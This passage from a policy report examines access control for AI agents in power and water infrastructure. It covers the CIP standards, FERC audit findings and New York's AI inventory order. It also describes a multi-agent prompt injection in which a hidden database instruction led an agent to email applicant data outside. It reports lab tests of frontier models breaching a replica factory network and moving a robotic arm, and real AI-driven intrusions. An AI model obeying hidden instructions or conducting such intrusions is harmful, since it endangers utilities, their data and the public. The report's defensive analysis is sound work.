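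These results are weaker than they look, because one success in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The injections were also direct. A stronger login could help against those by keeping the attacker out, but it would not stop an indirect injection, such as an instruction hidden in a maintenance manual. Ganie's roles mainly restrict who can reach the agent and what they can ask it to do, whereas Microsoft's also restrict what the agent can reach.

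### When one agent's output steers another

The largest gap in Microsoft's system is in controlling the flow of information between agents. Malik and colleagues write that their rules, which apply to one agent at a time, do not fully cover cases where one agent's output becomes another's input. Their agents appear to work this way. The first classifies incidents and passes its findings to a second, which plans repairs and passes the plan to a third, which carries them out. An attacker who misled the first agent might influence the third without breaking any rule.

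*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on agents protected by CaMeL, which splits an agent between two language models. One sees only the user's instructions and writes a program for the agent to follow. The other reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. A malicious email can therefore affect the content of a summary but cannot add a step to the program.

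The researchers connected three such agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the hidden text as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. Although all three agents worked as designed, the third took the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email.

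The remedy was to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that blocks any tool's output from entering the instruction channel. The researchers then tried 949 attacks on each of five language models. On average, 12.9% succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% against agents with individual protection and none against agents with separate channels. Most of the benefit came from protecting each agent, but the few attacks that got past individual protection had all crossed from one agent to another. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might have succeeded.

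The protection also made the agents less capable. On a separate set of professional tasks, individual protection reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, individual protection reduced it by 13.4 points and separate channels by less than one. An operator that already protects its agents individually would therefore lose little by separating the channels. Microsoft would first have to accept the larger reduction from individual protection, because its agents have no comparable protection against untrusted text. Playbooks make this less urgent, since a misled agent can start only changes that engineers have already written, though it could still start one on the wrong router.

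### Older industrial equipment

Microsoft's system runs on modern equipment in a network that one company controls. Power and water operators' control networks are much less suited to such a system. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, warns that applying office security methods wholesale to control networks is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Operators often share accounts, and many control networks keep few logs. Most have no authentication or encryption, and a controller that obeys any command it receives cannot check a compound identity.

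This is unlikely to change soon. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, describes earlier CISA research in *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). CISA interviewed operators about why they had not widely adopted the technology that would secure their older industrial protocols.

Part of Microsoft's design could still work, because its agents never connect to a router directly and the checks run in software between the two. The hypothetical water utility could put a gateway in front of its old pump controllers to check who is making a request, which pump it is for and whether the requested speed is within limits. CISA suggests similar measures, including using gateways to add authentication to old protocols and setting separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller.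 But the pumps would still accept commands from anyone who got past the gateway, so the utility would depend on segmentation much more than Microsoft does.

Compound identity would be harder to copy because the system that protects the equipment must recognise the person who delegated the task, and CISA advises against directly connecting the identity systems of business and control networks. For an agent on the business network to read a pump controller, the utility would need a separate account for the engineer inside the control network and some way to match the two. Where operators share one account, the agent would be limited only to what the whole shift is allowed to do. CISA also considers emergency access non-negotiable. An engineer must be able to stop a pump when the identity service is down, so the utility needs a tightly monitored way to bypass its own checks.

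Reading data can also cause harm in a control network. Some old devices use protocols so fragile that a scan can interrupt the process the devices control, so an agent that queried every controller for its status could cause a fault. The December principles allow for a copy of the historian in the buffer zone, which is a safer source.

Playbooks probably transfer best in principle, since plant engineers already rely on written procedures and simple automatic sequences. But playbooks are hard to test in a plant. Microsoft can restore a router's saved settings if a repair goes wrong, and its system checks for a spare before taking a device out of service. CISA notes that even for software updates, a separate test environment may be too expensive or impossible. A utility with one chlorine pump has no spare to try a new playbook on, so it may have to wait for planned maintenance and run the test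 with someone standing next to the pump.

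## The North American power grid, where access rules are mandatory

Unlike the allied guidance, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the companies that run the North American power grid. They include rules on who may access those companies' control systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate electricity, approves them or sends them back. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger protections for the grid's less critical systems (Federal Register, 2026).

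Regional organisations working under NERC carry out most audits, and FERC leads a few itself. A company that breaks a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation. NERC did not write the standards with AI in mind, so they cover an AI system only where an existing rule on accounts, software or information applies to it.

### Which companies and systems the rules cover

The standards protect the bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage network and the larger power plants. This excludes most local distribution lines and the hypothetical water utility, whose backup generator is far too small to count. A better example here is an imaginary electricity company whose control centre runs much of a state's transmission network.

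A power company must sort its control systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. The main access rules, in NERC's *CIP-004-7*, apply to high-impact systems and, for the most part, to medium-impact systems that someone could reach from outside over a network. They also apply to the firewalls and login servers that protect those systems. A company with only low-impact systems is exempt from CIP-004-7, though another standard requires some basic protections.

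### Granting, reviewing and revoking access

Before an employee or contractor gets access, the company must train them, confirm their identity and check seven years of criminal records. Requirements R4, R5 and R6 govern the access itself.

| Requirement | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| R4: authorisation | Authorise electronic access and unescorted entry according to need | When granting access |
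| R4: records | Verify that everyone with active access has an authorisation record | Every calendar quarter |
| R4: permissions | Verify that the permissions of all accounts, groups and roles are correct and necessary | At least every 15 calendar months |
| R5: departures | Remove the person's unescorted entry and interactive remote access | Within 24 hours |
| R5: transfers | Revoke access that the person no longer needs | By the end of the day after the company decides they no longer need it |
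| R5: remaining accounts on high-impact systems | Revoke the person's own accounts, and change shared passwords they knew | Usually within 30 days |
| R6: protected information | Authorise access by need, review it, and remove it when someone leaves | Before granting access, every 15 months, and by the end of the day after departure |

R6 protects information about grid control systems that could help someone break into them or otherwise threaten their security, as FERC's *Letter Order Approving Reliability Standards CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3* (2021) explains. Under R6, a person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so someone who holds an encrypted network diagram but not the key does not have access.

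These rules are much easier to audit than the allied guidance, because they set deadlines and require the company to keep its evidence for three years. Two engineers can interpret a principle like "least privilege" differently, but an auditor can easily check whether the company has a record of last quarter's comparison of access lists.

However, the rules fit people better than programs. NERC says CIP-004-7 is meant to reduce risk from "individuals" who access grid systems, and a later version, *CIP-004-8*, uses the same word. An AI agent cannot take the required training or pass a criminal records check. The quarterly check covers individuals, so a company might leave agents out of it. The deadlines in R5 begin when a person leaves or changes jobs, and nothing comparable happens to an agent when its project ends. The 15-month review fits agents better because it covers "all user accounts",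 which would probably include an agent's.

### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

A FERC staff report released on 13 October 2026, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, covers confidential audits of several American companies in the year to September. Most of the companies' security measures met the mandatory requirements, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that specialises in the CIP standards.

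One of the report's three lessons concerns AI tools, which auditors found increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. The companies generally had the tools under control but handled the tools' access differently.

An assistant can give people access that nobody meant to grant. Suppose the electricity company connects one to a document store that includes diagrams of its substation networks. A new employee who isn't allowed to see the diagrams asks how a substation's firewall works, and the assistant uses them to answer. The list of people allowed to open the files is still correct, so reviewing it would not reveal the problem. This is another confused deputy, and the company could prevent it by making the assistant search only the files that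 the person asking may open.

FERC's staff linked the access that AI tools provide to R4, R5 and R6. They also discussed AI under four other CIP standards, which cover network boundaries, system security, information protection and suppliers. Companies may decline to adopt the recommended practices that go beyond the standards. The report creates no new standard, and such staff reports have limited authority. The previous year's edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), states that its contents do not bind the Commission. Still, the report gives companies notice that auditors may ask about AI tools left out of access reviews.

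A finding about "several" companies can't show how common these tools are across the grid. It is still valuable because auditors examined the companies' systems and records instead of relying on a survey. It shows that general-purpose assistants have already reached some of the most tightly regulated networks in American infrastructure.

The auditors also found that companies had failed to classify some systems properly. In two cases, a parent company or a contractor controlled power plants for several operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems low impact, although the systems together met the criteria for medium impact. Some owners of new solar, wind or battery plants had not classified their systems at all, and one ran above the size threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC.

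FERC did not attribute these mistakes to AI, but AI could make the first kind more common. If one AI service controlled fifty small solar plants for fifty owners, each owner might reasonably think its own plant unimportant. An attacker who took over the service could disconnect all fifty at once.

### When an approved assistant changes

Access rules work best when an approved system stays roughly the same until its next review. AI products often change sooner, because a vendor can add features or replace the model under the same product name without the customer requesting it.

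Suppose that in February the electricity company approves an assistant to answer engineers' questions using maintenance manuals. The assistant runs on the vendor's servers and has read-only access. In March the vendor adds a connector, a feature that links the assistant to another system, and an administrator turns it on for the control centre's alarm system. The assistant can now read alarms and mark them as resolved. In June the vendor replaces the underlying model.

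CIP-004 R4 requires the company to authorise electronic access, so the connector should need approval if it requires a new account or wider permissions. If the administrator skips that step, the mistake may go unnoticed for some time. The quarterly check covers only authorisation records, so an existing account can pass even if its permissions have grown. The permissions review would reveal the problem, but if the company did one in February, the next is not due until May of the following year.

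The connector might instead use each engineer's own login. The assistant would then act with permissions the company had already approved for that engineer, so checks under CIP-004 would probably not flag a problem. But those permissions were safe to grant partly because the engineer would notice a strange-looking alarm. A language model might mark the same alarm as resolved because of a misleading sentence in a maintenance note.

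CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, requires the company to record a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system, listing items such as the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. MRO, one of the regional organisations that enforce the standards, has published guidance on building these baselines. The company must authorise and document any change to the baseline. On high-impact systems, it must also check for changes at least once every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones, according to Texas RE, MRO's counterpart in Texas.

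A connector that installs a program on a control-centre computer would therefore be hard to miss, but one that runs entirely on the vendor's servers and uses a port that is already open would not change the baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a new model on those servers would not change it either.

| What changes | Would CIP-004 catch it? | Would CIP-010 catch it? |
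|---|---|---|
| The connector gets a new account in the alarm system | Yes, if the company requires authorisation for programs as well as people | Only if software, ports or another baseline item also changes |
| The assistant's existing account gets wider permissions | It should when someone grants them, otherwise at the next permissions review | Probably not |
| The connector uses an engineer's existing login | Probably not | Probably not |
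| The connector installs software on a control-centre computer | Only if access also changes | Yes |
| The vendor replaces the model on its own servers | No | No |
| The company installs a new model on a control-centre computer | Only if access also changes | Probably, as a change to installed software |

Other CIP standards add some protection. CIP-005, for example, requires a company to have a reason for the traffic it allows through the boundary around its control systems. A connector from the vendor's cloud might need a new firewall rule, and whoever approved the rule could ask what the connector does, but nobody has to ask if an existing rule already allows the traffic.

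Ampyx Cyber suggests reopening the approval of an AI tool whenever its account, permissions, connected data, model version or human approval steps change. It also suggests contract terms that require vendors to give notice of new features. This is sensible, but a power company would still depend on the vendor to report changes accurately and on its own staff to read the notices.

The company can protect itself better by setting the limit in the alarm system. If the assistant's account there can only read alarms, a connector's attempt to mark one as resolved will fail, even if nobody knew about the new feature. The company should also stop the assistant from using engineers' logins. A new model could still misread an alarm, so the company would need to test each version on alarms it already knows how to interpret correctly. If the vendor allows it, the company should keep the old version until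 the new one passes.

### New York's inventory of AI

A company cannot review an AI tool's access if it doesn't know it has the tool. New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, is trying to find out which AI tools utilities are using. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that regulators are concerned about utilities' "growing dependency" on AI and the new risks it creates for infrastructure.

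On 17 September 2026 the commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes two filings, both due by 16 November unless the commission granted an extension. In one, each utility has to describe its AI systems, what they are for and how much human oversight they have. In the other, it has to set out its rules for using AI, including how it tests systems before deployment and how people can override them.

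The order covers uses that the CIP standards don't, such as AI in a gas network or a billing office. But neither set of required contents specifically mentions accounts, permissions or network connections, which makes the order less useful for access control. A utility could accurately report "an assistant that helps engineers find documents, with human review" and leave out that the assistant can open the diagrams of every substation. The commission could fix this by asking which systems each tool can read, which it can change, and whose login it uses.

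Utilities can report only the AI they know about. They may overlook an AI feature a vendor has added to existing equipment, or a chatbot an employee uses without permission. Comparing the inventory with login records and network traffic would reveal some of these.

An inventory also goes out of date. The commission official who presented the order called it "step zero" and planned to propose that utilities report new uses as they arise. The commission's chair said utilities would file reports twice a year, but the order requires only the two November filings. Arizona's regulator has taken a gentler approach, requesting information from utilities through an inquiry and scheduling a workshop for October.

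### Who can compel whom

An American infrastructure operator's obligations depend heavily on its sector and state. CISA publishes much of the advice on AI access but has no general power to make private companies follow it.

| Authority | Whom it can compel | How |
|---|---|---|
| FERC, NERC and the regional organisations | Owners and operators of the bulk electric system | Mandatory standards, audits and fines |
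| New York Public Service Commission | Utilities it regulates in the state | Orders, including orders to disclose information |
| CISA | Federal civilian agencies | Binding operational directives, which it has no power to enforce |
| CISA, often with allied agencies | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |

CISA's directives cover matters such as which software flaws agencies must patch first. On 6 October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include companies that sell security products, proposed a directive for control networks. The proposal, which Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* examines, would require each agency to make a senior official or office accountable for its operational technology (OT) and to prioritise basic measures such as changing default passwords, multi-factor authentication, segmentation and backups.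 These measures are not specific to AI, but segmentation and better logins would also limit what an AI system or its user could reach.

Federal agencies have their own OT, including equipment that controls laboratories and large buildings, and many don't have a full list of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in September that only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirements for inventories of networked devices. A directive might also help private operators. If agencies refused to buy a controller that could not support separate user accounts, its maker would have a reason to add that feature for all its customers.

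Agencies do not always comply with these binding operational directives (BODs), however. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General examined a directive on secure settings for cloud services. By the June 2025 deadline, 88 of 102 agencies had not implemented all the mandatory policies, and almost eight months later 78 still had not. The Inspector General concluded that there is "no enforcement mechanism for BODs".

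These figures probably make the agencies look somewhat worse than they are, since an agency that missed one policy counted the same as one that missed them all. But replacing insecure controllers is usually harder than changing settings in a cloud service, so agencies would probably be even slower to comply with an OT directive. The proposal is worth adopting because it would produce inventories and make responsibility clearer, but it would do little for utilities in the near term.

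CISA has meanwhile ended six free, voluntary security assessments for infrastructure operators, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. The head of the coalition behind the proposed directive blamed "severe budget cuts". Small utilities stand to lose the most because they are the least able to pay for their own assessments.

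### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law covers more sectors in a single framework. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to regulate medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water and other essential sectors. These organisations must manage their cyber risks, including through access control policies and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. For the most important ones, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large European water company therefore has a general legal duty to control access, whereas American water systems have few cyber security obligations.

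NIS2 is less precise than CIP-004-7. It sets no 24-hour deadline for removing a former employee's access and requires no quarterly check of access records, although national rules can add detail. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for AI used as a safety component in infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but they do not yet apply.

The United Kingdom's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Regulators for each sector judge whether operators comply, and the 2018 rules allowed fines of up to £17 million. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to raise the maximum fine and extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. The extension matters for AI because an operator's AI tools often depend on such companies.

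A broad duty can adapt to AI without new legislation, since a regulator can decide that giving an agent an administrator's login is not "appropriate". But the operator may not learn how the regulator interprets the duty until an inspection. An American grid company can be more certain which records it must keep, but the precise rules it follows leave gaps when the technology changes.

### The case against relying on mandates

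Mandatory standards take a long time to change. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (August 2020) explained the new rules on protected information. FERC approved the rules in December 2021, and they took effect in January 2024. If NERC published a draft rule on AI agents today and it moved at the same pace, grid companies would have to comply from about May 2030.

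The CIP standards took even longer to account for virtual machines, which let one physical computer run as several separate ones. Businesses were using virtual machines widely by the late 2000s, but FERC didn't approve standards updated for them until March 2026. Some of the caution is justified, because a badly written rule could force hundreds of companies to make the same mistake, but AI products can change several times a year.

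Compliance also takes up security staff's time. A single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. At a small company, additional reports on AI might take up the hours staff would have spent removing unnecessary permissions. Auditors can also check more easily that a review took place than that it was careful. A company could verify its agent's permissions every 15 months, record each time that they were "necessary", and never ask whether the agent could do its job with fewer.

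Voluntary guidance avoids some of these problems. The allied agencies published detailed advice on agents in May 2026, long before a binding standard could have covered them. But it is hard to tell whether anyone follows such advice, whereas FERC's auditors could inspect companies' networks and see how they controlled their AI tools. Guidance and mandates work best together, with guidance for new risks and mandates for measures that have proved useful and are easy to check.

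NERC could speed this up by clarifying that the existing access rules cover programs as well as people. It already plans to examine access to protected information in its 2027 audits, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*. Even without a clarification, the electricity company could add every AI agent to its quarterly access check now, name an employee responsible for each one, and disable an agent's account within 24 hours of its project ending.

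## AI-run intrusions in 2026 and what access limits can stop

The rules for the North American grid give a company 24 hours to remove a departing employee's access and up to 15 months between permission reviews. An attacker with AI agents can work much faster. In October 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen reported that AI models had attacked a replica of a factory's systems in its laboratory and met all eight objectives the company had set. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that in one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the equipment in just over 16 minutes.

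### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

The laboratory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen arranged them in layers like those of a working factory and isolated the network from the outside world. The attackers were frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models. Booz Allen gave them the boundaries between the subnetworks, but no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

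The network had firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers. These slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and on one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. In the final test, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it. The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, a safety rule that a real attacker would not follow.

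The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own standard protocols. One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to fourteen devices in both of the factory's production areas, including every programmable controller it had identified. An intruder that took over that gateway could reach all fourteen. Two gateways, each serving one area, would have confined the intruder to one area, at least until it found another way into the other.

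Segmentation gave less protection in this test than operators might hope. A firewall between two zones lets approved traffic through, so an intruder who controls an approved computer can use the same route. A push-based connection would offer no route back in, but a factory also has to send commands to its machines.

The test is good evidence that frontier models can get through a layered industrial network with ordinary defences, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in a real plant. Booz Allen built the network and chose the objectives, and a plant without default passwords would have been harder to attack. The eight successes are a count of objectives met, not of attempts, so they don't give a success rate. The 16 minutes come from a single run, which may have been the fastest. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes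 that run as starting from a compromised perimeter, so the figure seems to leave out the time an attacker would need to break in from the internet.

Booz Allen also sells protection against such attacks. Its earlier study of network intrusions, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), tested 18 American and Chinese models and concluded that a leading one could take over an entire network without human direction. The company added a defensive product at about the same time, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. This commercial interest is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, though it does not make the results wrong.

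### How often models can plan an attack

Frenos, another security company, did measure a success rate, but only for planning attacks, not for carrying them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes 2,520 attempts by ten models to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received an objective and information about possible targets, and had to work out the steps.

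Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why a freely available model beat those three frontier models. The frontier models may have been worse at the task, or their safeguards may have made them refuse more often.

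The open-weight result matters because no company can block an attacker who runs a downloaded model. Even at a success rate of 36.2%, an attacker who made three attempts would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one workable plan, if the attempts were independent. The attacker would still have to recognise which plan would work. Trying the wrong one on a real plant might set off an alarm, but it might also do damage, because unexpected traffic can make industrial equipment malfunction even when an attack fails.

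Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that a better setup could have improved the models' results. The figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a well-equipped attacker could plan with the same models, but they don't show whether that attacker could get into the plant.

### What attackers have done

Reports of real attacks cover many more organisations but give much less detail. The main American source is CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026). An agentic offensive framework is a program that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyber attack. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

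CISA does not say how many incidents there were, or whether the attackers stole data, interrupted a service or reached control equipment. A spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert shows that infrastructure organisations are among the victims, but it provides no basis for estimating how common such attacks are.

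Britain's NCSC published its assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Part of the rise may reflect defenders learning to recognise the frameworks used in these attacks, though downtime is hard to overlook whatever its cause.

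The clearest figure for speed comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. The 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory is much faster, but it measures something different. The Canadian figure covers attacks on real organisations, starting when the attackers chose a target and ending with access to the cloud instead of a machine. It also describes particular incidents, not an average.

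Greig reports that breach-recovery companies told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. Those figures include breaches of every kind, so AI may explain only some of the increase. Greig also lists recent breaches at many American government bodies, including the departments of Defense, Treasury and Transportation. Their timing suggests that AI agents may have carried them out, but does not show that they did.

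The attackers range from beginners to governments. The FBI says that Artex, the framework now getting the most attention, lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. Microsoft has evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use it too. Google saw another framework, Cairn, in intrusions at American aerospace companies.

### How close they have come to control equipment

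Most of these reports concern ordinary computer networks. One case came closer to physical equipment. An attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, against several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to operational technology. According to Pogorelec, the industrial security company Dragos, which reported the case in May, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

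In August, American agencies including the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned of an "active cyber threat" to a family of Siemens industrial controllers. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat* quotes their advisory, which describes attackers using AI-generated scripts against American installations for "reconnaissance and capability development", meaning preparation for an attack rather than damage to a plant.

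Attackers have caused physical harm in other cases. Pogorelec reports that in the six months to October they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI generated malware* reports that a July attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota showed signs of Iranian involvement. These attacks show how much harm an outsider can do, but the harm is not evidence that the attackers used AI.

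People with modest skills could do some of this without AI agents. In December 2025 the FBI, CISA and NSA described pro-Russian activist groups that had gained access to control devices through poorly protected remote connections, in some cases causing physical damage. Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) relays the agencies' judgement that these groups were less sophisticated than the most capable attackers. A utility whose controllers are open to the internet therefore has an urgent problem even if nobody attacks it with an AI agent.

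The British and American agencies seem to disagree about how soon AI-run attacks will reach infrastructure. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warns that the United Kingdom faces them within two years, while CISA has already responded to incidents at infrastructure organisations. The two countries' experience may differ, and so may their definitions of an attack on infrastructure. For example, an AI agent could break into a water company's billing system without disrupting the water supply.

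### Old weaknesses and new speed

CISA says the frameworks let attackers target more organisations, faster and in more ways, but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit. The NCSC likewise says that none of the weaknesses involved are "new or novel". It adds that costs are lower because attackers can combine widely available frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

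Small operators lose the most from this. Suppose the hypothetical water utility has an old remote-login server with a flaw, and never installed the fix its maker released two years ago. A skilled attacker with limited time might never have bothered with a small town. An agent can try the town's server along with thousands of others with little extra effort, so the utility can no longer rely on being too small to attract an attack.

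Control equipment has also had some protection from its obscurity, because attacking such specialised equipment takes expertise and effort that have often deterred hackers (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). Experts told Alspach that AI is dramatically lowering that barrier. Engineers may already know about a weakness in a 20-year-old pump controller that is new to most of the people who can now exploit it. The agencies' conclusion is therefore less comforting for utilities than for an ordinary office.

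AI usually exploits known flaws, but there are exceptions. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to discover a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaching several Asian universities. According to Booz Allen, a model under test found new vulnerabilities by itself and broke into an outside network during the July incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The NCSC's December post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

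The agencies' conclusion therefore fairly describes typical attacks in late 2026, but operators should not assume it will stay true. This affects what they should spend money on, because installing updates closes only known flaws. Narrow permissions and segmentation limit an intruder whether the flaw was known or not.

### Matching each weakness to a limit

Three of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks are largely matters of access. One is a device that anyone on the internet can reach. CISA advises organisations to limit the number of such devices and to protect those they cannot take offline. If the water utility has a pump controller at a remote station that engineers operate from home, it could disconnect the controller from the internet and have the engineers connect through a jump host, with a physical security key as a second proof of identity. This adds a minute to each login.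 An agent scanning the internet would no longer find the controller, though it may find the jump host.

Another weakness is an account with more permissions than it needs. Program accounts are a particular concern because nobody may notice what they can do until an intruder uses them. CISA recommends that public-facing equipment and program accounts reach only the internal resources they need. At the utility, the program that makes nightly backups might have an administrator's login on every computer because that was the easiest way to install it. An intruder who stole that login would face no further barriers. If the program could only read the folders it copies, the intruder could read those folders but not change anything.

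A flat network, one without internal boundaries, lets a small break-in become a large one. If a utility's billing computers and pump controllers share a network, an agent that gets into billing can look for the pumps straight away. If the utility segments the network, it should allow only the few connections between them that somebody can justify. The quality of those connections matters because an intruder needs only one. In Booz Allen's result, the fourteen devices behind the factory's gateway shared one permitted route.

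A firewall rule or a missing permission blocks a request whether it arrives once a week or a thousand times a minute, while a security analyst can't keep up with the faster rate. But an agent can keep searching for the exception somebody forgot, and Booz Allen's models recovered from several dead ends. A rule that covers 95 of the utility's 100 controllers may have been good enough against a tired human intruder, but an agent is more likely to find the other five.

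### Which flaws to fix first

Utilities cannot install every update at once, especially where an update means stopping a pump. CISA advises them to deal with the highest-risk flaws first and refers them to its Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, on prioritising security updates by risk. Utilities don't have to follow the directive, but they can use it to decide the order of their own updates.

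That order depends heavily on exposure. Suppose the same serious flaw affects the utility's remote-login server and a controller inside the treatment plant. Anyone in the world can try to exploit it on the server, but an intruder must get through the server and the boundary around the control network to reach the controller. The utility should therefore update the server today, and can probably leave the controller until planned maintenance, as long as the boundary holds. If the controller also has a forgotten internet connection, updating it is just as urgent.

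When an update has to wait, CISA suggests removing the device or adding another safeguard. For a controller, cutting an unnecessary internet connection is often the better first step even if an update is available. It takes less time, usually does not interrupt the pump, and protects against flaws nobody has found yet. The utility first has to know which devices are exposed, so it should regularly scan its own internet addresses and compare the results with its equipment list.

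### Stopping an intruder in time

Access limits give defenders time, but a person or an automated system still has to respond within it. If attackers can go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, an employee who reads the security alerts each morning may see them long after the damage is done. CISA advises organisations to name people in advance who may take approved and tested steps to contain an attack. At the utility, the night operator could then disable an account or cut the link between the business and control networks without first finding a manager.

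Even that may be too slow for an attack that takes 16 minutes. The utility could automatically lock any office account that suddenly tries to log in to dozens of computers. A mistaken lock would only inconvenience one employee. Automatically cutting the link to the control network is riskier, since an attacker could trigger the cutoff to deprive staff of their readings. It makes sense only if the utility has tested that the plant can run safely without the link.

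CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, security tools that have stopped working, and unusual outgoing traffic. It also advises keeping logs on a separate, protected system. Burst detection suits the fast attacks in the November reports, but Thomas told Sabin that an agent inside an industrial network can map it quietly over weeks because "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". An operator that tunes its alarms only for speed could miss an agent slowly mapping its equipment. Limiting which devices each account can see would help against both slow and fast agents.

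The day after CISA's alert, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, the bureau's own six-step resilience programme. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes him on the aim of getting possible intrusions reported quickly to people who can respond. Fast reporting matters more when attackers pursue many organisations at once, because a warning from the first utility attacked may reach others before the attackers do.

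### Attacks through an operator's own AI

In all the attacks described so far, the intruder supplied the AI. An attacker can also use a victim's own AI system against the victim, for instance by hiding an instruction in an invoice that a utility's scheduling agent will read.

The November alert covers intruders who use their own AI. CISA does not say that any of them took over a victim's AI system, and it gives no count of such attacks. It asks organisations to rehearse for incidents such as stolen identities, abuse of programming interfaces and exposed passwords, but its examples do not include manipulation of an AI agent. The cases in the May guidance, such as the purchasing agent that approved fraudulent payments, are invented. Amazon's incident with Kiro involved an operator's own AI but no attacker.

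A low count of these attacks would be hard to interpret because a misled agent's logs can look normal, and the victim may record the attack as an employee's mistake or ordinary fraud. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in experiments on connected agents that such attacks can work, but they did not measure how often anyone tries them on a utility.

The same access limits offer quite different protection against the two kinds of attack.

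| Measure | Against an intruder who brings an AI agent | Against hidden instructions to the operator's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking devices off the internet | Removes a way in | Little help if the instructions arrive by email |
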